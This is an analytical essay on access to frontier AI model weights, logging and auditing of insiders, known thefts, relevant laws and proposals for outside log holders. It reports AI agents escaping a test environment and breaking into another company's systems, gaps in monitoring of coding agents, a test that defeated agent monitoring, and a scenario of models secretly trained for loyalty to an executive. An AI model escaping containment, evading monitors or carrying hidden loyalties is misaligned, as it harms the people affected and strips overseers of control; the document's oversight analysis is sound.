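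## Who can reach a frontier model's weights, and what is logged when they do?

No equivalent of TIGTA inspects AI companies' logs and publishes what it finds. Outsiders depend mainly on the companies' own safety frameworks (policies for managing severe risks), system cards (reports on individual models) and risk reports. As of late 2026, these documents explain in general terms how staff get weight access, which bypasses the inference gateway. They reveal very little about how many people have that access or which of their actions are logged.

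Some staff need access to the weights for much the same reason that DBAs need access to data. They can't do their work through the gateway, which only passes requests to a finished model. Researchers train new versions of a model and study its internals, and engineers load it onto the machines that serve customers.

### What the companies say about approval and logging

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed its most capable model under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It announced that weight access now required two people's authorisation and that it limited how fast data could leave its network. The limit works because weights are very large files. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours, which would give the security team some time to notice. The limit does not affect what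 somebody does with the weights inside the company's own systems.

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an older set of recommendations to the industry, calls for a stricter arrangement in which no one has permanent access to critical systems. This closely resembles Google's just-in-time grants. The document doesn't show that Anthropic itself works this way throughout.

In a 2024 account of its research security, OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to storage holding model weights, and that the access expired unless renewed. Google has published more than OpenAI about how it controls its engineers' access to the systems that serve users, but it does not appear to have said how far the same rules apply to the machines Google DeepMind uses to train new models.

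In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents like these to model the controls at a typical leading AI company. They found fairly detailed descriptions of controls such as access restrictions and monitoring, but nothing that identified who sets the access policy these controls enforce. They accept that companies may have such a person and not mention it. The gap still matters to an outsider, because whoever writes the policy can widen access without breaking any rule.

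The companies disclose even less about logging. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. It plans to use AI to search these records for signs of misconduct by insiders, whether people or AI systems. The May version had the same goal and date. Anthropic presumably logs a good deal already, but it is probably not yet confident that its records are complete, since this is still a goal.

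Anthropic has made more progress on integrity. It now signs all its internal token traffic, the text fragments that its models read and produce, to detect alterations. The signatures have already revealed one harmless fault. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. Both measures protect the record of traffic that Anthropic's systems carry, but neither would create a record if somebody ran the model outside that traffic.

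The public version of the roadmap is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees receive the full version, so they can see the redacted details of the protections, some of which are meant to monitor staff.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research institute RAND, is the best-known proposal for protecting weights. It defines five security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. The first level should stop amateurs, the second skilled individual hackers, and the third criminal groups and many insiders, such as a disgruntled employee. The fourth is for lower-priority operations by the most capable states, and the fifth is for operations that those states treat as a top priority.

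Several of their recommendations concern insiders:

- keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with authorised access;
- make staff use the weights through hardened interfaces, which let them run a model but make it hard to extract the weights;
- require several people to approve sensitive access;
- use hardware that protects the weights even while a model is running.

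These measures would also make logging easier. A company with hundreds of copies of its weights may not know where they all are, so keeping only a few makes them easier to monitor. A hardened interface gives the company a place to record each use. Protected hardware can keep even the machine's administrator from reading the weights, on the same principle as Amazon's servers without an operator login.

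No law requires companies to meet RAND's proposed levels. Google DeepMind recommends levels two through four in its safety framework, depending on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. These are targets, and Google has not published an outside assessment of which level it meets. No leading company appears to claim that it has reached level four or five.

Anthropic aims for its models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In May 2026 it doubted that cutting its most sensitive systems off from the internet was feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much this isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to match the isolation. The target date for its wider programme of security improvements is July 2027.

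### Insiders whom the protections leave out

The ASL-3 standard also does not cover threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 risk report that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved" (quoted in Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic therefore does not promise that two-person authorisation would stop, for example, an engineer who works with a foreign intelligence service.

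Cloud providers' staff are harder to classify. Anthropic runs its models partly on Amazon's and Google's machines, and employees of those companies may be able to reach systems that process the weights. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" in Anthropic's policy cannot sensibly include these people. If so, the exclusion for insiders does not apply to them, and Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from them without showing that it can. If they do count as insiders, the promise does not cover the most sophisticated among them. Either way, the public does not know how many cloud employees could reach the weights or whether Anthropic would receive a log entry if one did.

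### What OpenAI's 99.9% measures

OpenAI has reported that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for misbehaviour by AI agents, which are programs that write and run code with limited supervision. The traffic consists of these agents' work, so the figure does not measure what share of staff access to model weights is logged.

Suppose agents run a million coding sessions in a month and the system monitors 999,000 of them, or 99.9%. If engineers also load a model's weights directly ten times that month, the figure stays the same whether OpenAI logs all ten loads or none, because it covers only agent sessions.

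The missing 0.1% would be 1,000 sessions in this example. The gap is small if random faults caused it, but it could be serious if the sessions all come from one team or one kind of work, and the percentage alone doesn't show which is the case. Carlucci and colleagues also point to limits in the monitoring that companies describe publicly, including excluded categories of code and a 30-minute delay, which may be too long when an agent works quickly.

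Monitoring AI agents still helps somewhat against human insiders. An employee who asks an agent to find and copy the weights may set off an alarm that he would have avoided by working alone. As staff delegate more work to agents, this monitoring will cover more of what they do. But the people with the broadest access will probably keep some way of working without an agent, if only to repair things when the agents fail.

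### What outsiders have checked

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic hold general security certifications, for which an outside firm checks controls such as access management. These certifications give some assurance that a company runs an orderly security programme, but the public cannot learn from them whether every use of a frontier model's weights is logged.

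More thorough tests have focused on AI agents. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that David Rein of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security. He found several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that such tests are worthwhile and that the companies' own descriptions are not enough.

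Outsiders have less freedom after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation at OpenAI consisted of three researchers working at its offices for six days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Six days may be enough to reconstruct one incident from existing records, but it is very little time to find out which records are missing.

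| Subject | What companies state | What outsiders have checked | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has weight access | They restrict it | No published check | How many people, in which jobs, and how many at cloud providers |
| Approval | Two people at Anthropic; more than one approver at OpenAI, with an expiry date | General access controls, for certification | Who sets the policy and how often approvers refuse |
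| Logging of weight access | Anthropic aims for comprehensive central records by January 2027 | No published check | Which actions produce an entry and who can change the logging |
| Monitoring of AI agents | OpenAI covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic | One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system | What the monitoring excludes |

These companies have good reasons not to publish who can access the weights, since spies could target those people, so the gaps in their disclosures do not show that controls are missing. But the disclosures also do not show whether the companies' logs are excellent or poor.

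### Known thefts from AI companies

The best-documented insider theft is from Google, where software engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential files to a personal account over about a year from May 2022, while building ties with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files were about the chips, machines and software in Google's AI data centres, and the charges did not include model weights.

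According to the indictment, Google searched Ding's network history in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing, and found the earlier uploads. The record had therefore existed for more than a year before anyone recognised what it contained. As in the older cases, it was more useful for establishing what had happened than for alerting anyone at the time.

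In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, for allegedly taking trade secrets about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. xAI did not publicly establish that the material included weights. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. This was sabotage rather than theft, but it shows that someone fairly junior can sometimes alter a model under development.

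Weights have leaked from people outside the companies that made them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of Mistral's older models. Both leaks became known because somebody published the weights.

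There appears to be no confirmed public case of an employee stealing the weights of a leading company's most capable model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the original model keeps working after its weights are copied, so a theft could go unnoticed, and a company that discovered one might prefer not to announce it.

### What the law requires

Whether a company would have to disclose a theft of weights depends on where it operates and what the thief did with them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, including by its own staff, and how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state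 every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has almost the same text on these points, according to Delaney and colleagues. They add that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company could therefore comply while logging very little, if it described its practices accurately and followed them.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Unauthorised access to weights, or copying of them, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An employee who copied a model and sold it would not trigger this duty unless someone was killed or injured as a result. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger it either.

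In its June 2026 proposal for a national law, Anthropic (2026) recommends a wider definition that would cover any unauthorised removal of a model's weights, and any deliberate and malicious change to them, even if nobody is hurt. This would close much of the gap, but it would not clearly cover an employee who ran the model for his own purposes inside the company's systems and took nothing.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about insiders. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. For unreleased models, the code's security measures include a registry of all stored copies of the weights, regular reviews of who may access them, and background checks on people with access.

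Signatories must also describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may know considerably more than the public. But the code binds only those who sign it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the act.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The internal controls could include logging access to model weights, but this will depend on what each company asks its auditor to examine.

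In an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments, from July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to give only people whose jobs require it access to unreleased model weights and to run programmes for detecting insider threats. More than three years later, the public still can't tell how many people have that access.

### Proposals to disclose the number of people

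Two groups proposed in 2026 that companies disclose who has access to their internal models. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees can use these models, how senior they are and what restrictions apply at each tier of access. Delaney and colleagues want separate counts of the people who can send requests to a model, train it further or reach its weights. They include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might otherwise guard less carefully. They also want companies to say whether they log all interactions with their internal models and check the logs for unusual patterns.

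As with DBAs, risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each person had an independent 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of being willing to steal a model, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 5% with 50 people and about 39% with 500. An outsider who knew only that a company "restricts" access could not tell whether 50 people had it or 500.

A count by tier could easily be too low. It might include the researchers with permission to open the weights but omit cloud providers' staff and the administrators of the storage and permission systems, who could give themselves access. A count of employees and contractors also leaves out AI agents, although Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to sensitive systems, including those that hold weights. A useful count would include everyone and everything able to reach the weights, with or without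 formal permission.

Delaney and colleagues recommend giving the details on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and sharing sensitive details only with trusted outsiders. Such secrecy seems sensible for the design of a monitoring system, but there is less reason to withhold an approximate headcount, since a thief would learn very little from "about 50" or "about 500". Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would also need enough expertise to question what they received.

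### Auditing whether the log is complete

A company's description of its logging can be accurate but omit a route to the weights, so somebody has to test it. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up internal audit teams that report to the board, as banks and listed companies do. Part of their work would be to examine access controls, logging and the protection of weights in live systems, including whether the logs capture the relevant interactions.

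Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing such a team. The company's own employees can examine the most sensitive systems without sending data elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent, but its auditors need access to the secrets the company is trying to protect, which makes them additional insiders. A mixed team can restrict the most sensitive material to internal auditors and let outside specialists work from their answers. METR reviewed one of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk largely in this way, relying more on answers to detailed questions than on direct inspection. Outside reviewers can't learn from such answers about a route to the weights that the company's own staff don't know about.

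The audits would also have to be frequent. High-risk areas in other industries typically get one a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 in 2025. At that rate of growth, a list of who can reach the weights could be badly out of date before the next audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes independent audits of whole companies, including their information security and their internal use of models. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more non-public information and depend less on the company's statements. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level,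 and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than current arrangements allow. These evaluators might be well placed to compare the log of weight access with other records, but only if they can also access the storage, the machines and the permissions system.

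## What does the database record predict for logging staff with weight access?

Nobody outside the AI companies has published a test of the companies' logs of weight access. Until somebody does, the long experience with database administrators is probably the best guide to how these logs will fail, if the two situations are alike in the ways that matter.

### How the two situations correspond

| At the bank | At an AI company | How close is the match? |
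|---|---|---|
| The application that clerks use | The inference gateway | Close: each logs only the requests it receives |
| The customer database | The stored weights and the machines that have loaded them | Close for copying, looser for use, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them |
| DBAs and system administrators | Staff with access to the storage or the cluster (the linked machines that train and run models) | Close, but many of these people are researchers |
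| The native database audit | Separate logs from the storage, the cluster and the research tools | Loose: no single program handles every use of the weights |
| A backup | A checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training | Close: somebody can use either one elsewhere, out of reach of the original's logs |
| A shared service account | An account under which automated jobs or AI agents run | Close if several people can direct the same job or agent |

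A gateway cannot log a request that never reaches it, just as the bank's application could not log the DBA's query. This is the most important similarity, and it does not depend on any detail of databases.

The comparison between databases and weights is weakest on how access gets recorded, and the difference makes logging harder for the AI company. A DBA's query still goes through the database engine, which can record it. Weights are files that any suitable program can load, so the company has to collect records from several places, with no guarantee that together they cover all access. In this respect, its weights are more like the bank's backups than its live database.

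### Where the AI company has it easier

An AI company may have fewer systems and people to watch than the IRS did. The IRS had to connect more than 300 systems to its central store, while a company's most valuable model is one set of files. According to a RAND report on protecting research insights, a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The number of people who can reach those servers is not public, so this advantage may be smaller than it looks.

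The size of the weight files helps more. At 10 megabytes a second, a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), each stored in 16 bits, would take about 56 hours to leave a network. Certegy's 8.4 million stolen records, at 500 bytes each, would take seven minutes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A cap on outgoing data therefore limits theft even through a route that nobody has thought of and no log covers. Ordinary text also compresses much better than weights do, so a company that compresses its models' answers can set a tighter cap without cutting off its customers.

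Thieves can compress weights too, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compression to about one bit per parameter is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. The trillion-parameter model would then take up 125 gigabytes, which a thief could transfer out in three and a half hours. A cap also doesn't stop somebody from carrying disks out of the building, which is apparently how Sullivan removed Certegy's data.

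*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests also checking that every message leaving an inference server matches a request that came in. This is a simple form of reconciliation, and unlike most of the bank's checks, it could stop the data before it left.

A thief also needs many scarce, specialised chips to run a leading model, whereas anyone could open Certegy's customer list on an ordinary computer. This is more of an obstacle to a lone employee than to a foreign state, and it doesn't hinder someone who runs the model on the company's own machines. Records of which jobs ran on which chips could be an independent check on that kind of use if a separate team keeps them.

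### Where it is harder

Banks can close accounts and issue new cards after bank details are stolen, but nobody can recall stolen weights. RAND describes the thief as having "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", and the copy remains useful until newer models make it obsolete. A detective control is therefore less valuable for weights than for bank details. Catching Sullivan after a month would have protected most of the records he stole from Certegy over five years. An AI company may lose the full weights in the first successful copy, and a log entry read a week later can then only help to identify the thief.

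Research also requires direct access far more often than database administration does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, lists four kinds of work that need it: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). An AI company therefore has to accept many direct uses of its weights as normal work, which makes misuse harder to recognise than it is for a bank, which can treat almost any direct read of its customer table as suspicious.

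Some administrators may be AI agents. Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products*, a summary of a post by Anthropic, reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. An agent with this access might be able to change the logging, as a DBA can. If several employees can instruct the agent, the account name in the log won't show which of them was responsible. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at such models.

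Overall, weights should be easier than customer records to keep inside the building. Misuse that stays inside will probably be harder to recognise.

### Six predictions

These predictions are inferences from the database record, not findings about any company. They cover the leading AI companies through the end of 2028, and the percentages are rough judgements.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
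|---|---|---|
| Gateway logs will cover ordinary use well, while logs of direct weight access have large gaps | 90% | Outside testers try every known route to the weights, and the companies log these uses as reliably as gateway requests |
| Lists of copies, accounts and routes will fail more often than the cryptography | 85% | Audits of several companies trace more failures to broken encryption or signatures than to something missing from a list |
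| Exceptions for research and emergencies will accumulate | 75% | The number of open exceptions stays level or falls for two years at most of the companies |
| At most companies, somebody with weight access will also be able to change what the log records | 75% | Auditors check the permissions at most of the companies and find nobody who can do both |
| Companies will collect more entries than they properly review | 65% | Testers commit harmless violations without warning, and reviewers at most companies question them within a day |
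| When insiders misuse weights, the first sign will usually come from something other than the log | 70% | Most confirmed cases, including those reported only to regulators, begin with an alert from the log |

The prediction of a gap between gateway logs and logs of direct access has the highest confidence because the gap follows largely from how the systems are built. The companies' disclosures are consistent with it, since OpenAI's 99.9% figure and Anthropic's signed token traffic both concern activity that already passes through monitored systems. The prediction would be wrong if companies forced every use of the weights through a few programs that logged as well as the gateway does.

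In the court cases and audits, Opexus overlooked an account, the NSA lost the spreadsheet behind its count of privileged users, and three parts of the IRS gave auditors three different lists of applications. None of the failures came from a broken hash function or cipher. AI companies create new checkpoints and variants of their models all the time and may keep retired ones, so their lists of models probably go out of date faster than the IRS's lists of applications did.

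Exceptions accumulate because people grant them to solve urgent problems and rarely see closing them as urgent. If a company grants two a week and closes 90% of them on time, about ten a year stay open, or about 30 after three years. At the IRS, the 14 privileged accounts on a cloud platform were still outside the PAM system more than two years after managers recorded the problem. The best evidence against this pattern comes from Google, which says it grants its most sensitive roles rarely enough to review each grant individually.

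The people who run a system usually know best how to log it, so they tend to get the job. Kazimierczyk's managers asked a DBA to plan the monitoring of DBAs, and analysts in some drug laboratories had administrator rights over their own results. We can be somewhat less confident that this will happen at large AI companies, because they have their own security teams. But an auditor would also have to check the security team's administrators and any agents that maintain the logging.

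The prediction about review is the least certain of the six. The IRS went over a year without reviewing important events in its research warehouse, even though it was receiving the log entries. AI models can read far more entries than people can, and Anthropic plans to use them for this. The models would still raise false alarms, and somebody would still have to ask the employee involved what he was doing. AI agents also produce many new entries to review.

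A shop was the first to notice the theft at Certegy, and in the CERT study of banks, people with no responsibility for security detected 61% of the incidents. Google reviewed Ding's network history only after learning of his presentation in Beijing. Public cases will be a biased test of this prediction, as they were for databases, but a few could still be informative. If 70% of cases came to light in some way other than a log alert, the chance that the first three would all begin with a log alert is 0.3³, or about 3%.

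### When the company's leaders are the people to watch

These predictions mostly concern employees whom someone else can discipline. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more worried about the people at the top. Their *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought, argues that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

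Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who seizes power today needs many helpers. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says these helpers' ethical standards limit what a would-be autocrat can do. Sufficiently capable AI systems could replace the helpers and would follow instructions far more readily.

The leaders of an AI company could gain control of such systems in several steps. As models become more dangerous, the company restricts access to them, even for most employees. These restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it makes him more productive or reduces the company's legal liability. Employees would find this hard to prevent, and fewer of them will need access once AI systems do most of the research. The executive could then have these systems train the next models to be secretly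 loyal to him. Governments or armed forces might use those models without knowing about this loyalty.

This scenario depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, when the three published their report. It also assumes that armed forces would hand over a great deal of power to machines, and that rival companies and government testers would fail to find the hidden loyalty. Forethought argues that military competition could rush the deployment, and that testers may have weaker AI than the company they are testing. These replies are plausible, but the full scenario still requires several uncertain steps. The case for including leaders in the logging does not depend on all of them, because an executive who used an unmonitored model against a competitor or a regulator would do serious harm.

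Controls designed for subordinates are weak here, as they were at the bank, because the leaders can overrule or replace whoever runs them. Suppose a chief executive tells his head of security that he needs to use a new model without logging because the logs might come up in a lawsuit. If she agrees, his access is authorised and raises no alarm.

The main protection left is that somebody may refuse or tell an outsider, which becomes less likely as fewer people are involved. Suppose an improper order needs the cooperation of 30 employees, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that none does is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If AI systems replace all but three of the employees, that chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

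#### What an outside holder of the log would change

Forethought recommends security that holds even against the most senior insiders. It proposes dividing model development among several teams and allowing access to models without safety training only through a service that logs their use. It also proposes storing a hash of the finished weights in several safe places, so that people can check the weights for later changes. This is the same idea as anchoring and has the same limit, because the weights would still match the hash if somebody had trained in a secret loyalty before it was taken.

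For the most dangerous capabilities, Forethought also wants companies to share logs and transcripts with several trusted parties. An executive cannot delete an outsider's copy of an entry or dismiss the outsider's staff. If he stops sending entries, the outsider can ask why. If the company must also report every exemption from logging to the outsider, a request like the one Berulis alleged at the labour board would leave evidence of who made it and who approved it. But the outsider receives only what the company's systems record, so it also needs the right to inspect those systems and look for other systems.

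Making one government agency the only outside holder would be unwise, because Davidson and his colleagues are just as worried about heads of state. They suggest including auditors, a significant number of employees, and legislators from all the major parties.

The leading companies have begun to give outsiders access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are strong by industry standards. Reuters does not say whether METR can see who has used the weights, or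 whether it keeps a copy of any log outside the company.

Such access still depends on the companies' consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that as recently as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK government's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic will also pay directly for the work of another embedded evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan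 to stop AI from going rogue*).

Davidson and his colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They reply that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, and that established safeguards are harder to remove. This supports setting up outside logging early, since an executive can decline to start it without explanation but has to explain cancelling an arrangement that has run for years.

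### Objections

AI companies are younger and richer than the IRS, and their staff are not DBAs, which is a good reason not to apply the IRS's rates to them. The predictions rely instead on kinds of failure that also turned up at the NSA and in private drug laboratories. Some of the six predictions depend on the comparison more than others. The one about gateway logs would be reasonable without any evidence from databases, while the one about how misuse comes to light relies heavily on old cases from other industries.

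A more serious objection is that AI companies can design their systems from scratch, while banks and tax agencies had to add controls to existing ones. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues shows what such a design might look like. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code can run there, and two people must authorise critical operations. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. AI models run their experiments outside the enclaves. A company that built all this would have a good chance of refuting the first prediction.

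Few companies are likely to have this level of security by 2028, however. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, but its members have not settled whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted disks, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guesses that most leading companies are between RAND's second and third levels. New systems also don't prevent ordinary mistakes. The IRS lost 33 months of SharePoint logs because it moved to a new service before turning on logging there.

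The third objection is that all this would slow safety research. Interpretability researchers need the weights, and Forethought acknowledges that technical staff frequently fine-tune models in their work. This is an argument against requiring approval for every run, but companies could require it only for rare acts, such as copying weights to a new place or changing the logging. Logging is much less intrusive than approval, and although research clusters may differ from databases, recording each time somebody loads a model should not delay anyone.

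Staff might also fear that the company will use the log against them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a detailed record of what researchers do could help leaders find a whistleblower. Companies could reduce this risk by logging only uses of the weights, not conversations, and by letting the log's outside holder see who has searched it.

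### Which measures the record favours

This ranking of measures against employees and intruders is also an inference. Measures rank higher if they still work when the log misses something, or if they address failures that have happened.

1. **Remove copies, accounts and direct routes.** A route that no longer exists needs no log. Google reached a similar conclusion after trying to detect misuse by recording what its engineers typed.
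2. **Cap the data that can leave.** This limits theft by routes nobody has listed, but it does not affect misuse inside the company.
3. **Send the log to people whom the logged staff do not control.** This addresses the oldest weakness in the database record, and it is more useful if the log also shows every change to the logging policy.
4. **Check the lists and the log against other sources.** TIGTA found large gaps by comparing one day's files from seven systems. Unannounced tests would also show whether anybody reads the entries.
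5. **Require a second person for rare and serious acts.** This works well only while the approver is independent and has few requests to consider.
6. **Record sessions and look for unusual behaviour.** Recordings help investigators afterwards, but the false alarms are hard to manage when unusual work is part of the job.
7. **Make the log tamper-evident.** This is worth doing because it needs few resources. It comes last because it adds nothing about acts that the log never recorded.

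Sending the log to outsiders should be the first safeguard against misuse by a company's leaders, since they can reverse most of the other measures on their own authority. Removing access can even make this risk worse. If a company cuts the number of people who can use its best model from 50 to five, it has fewer potential thieves but also fewer people who might notice what an executive is doing with the model. The company could limit both risks by letting very few people copy the weights, letting many more use the model through the gateway, and sending logs of both activities to several outsiders.
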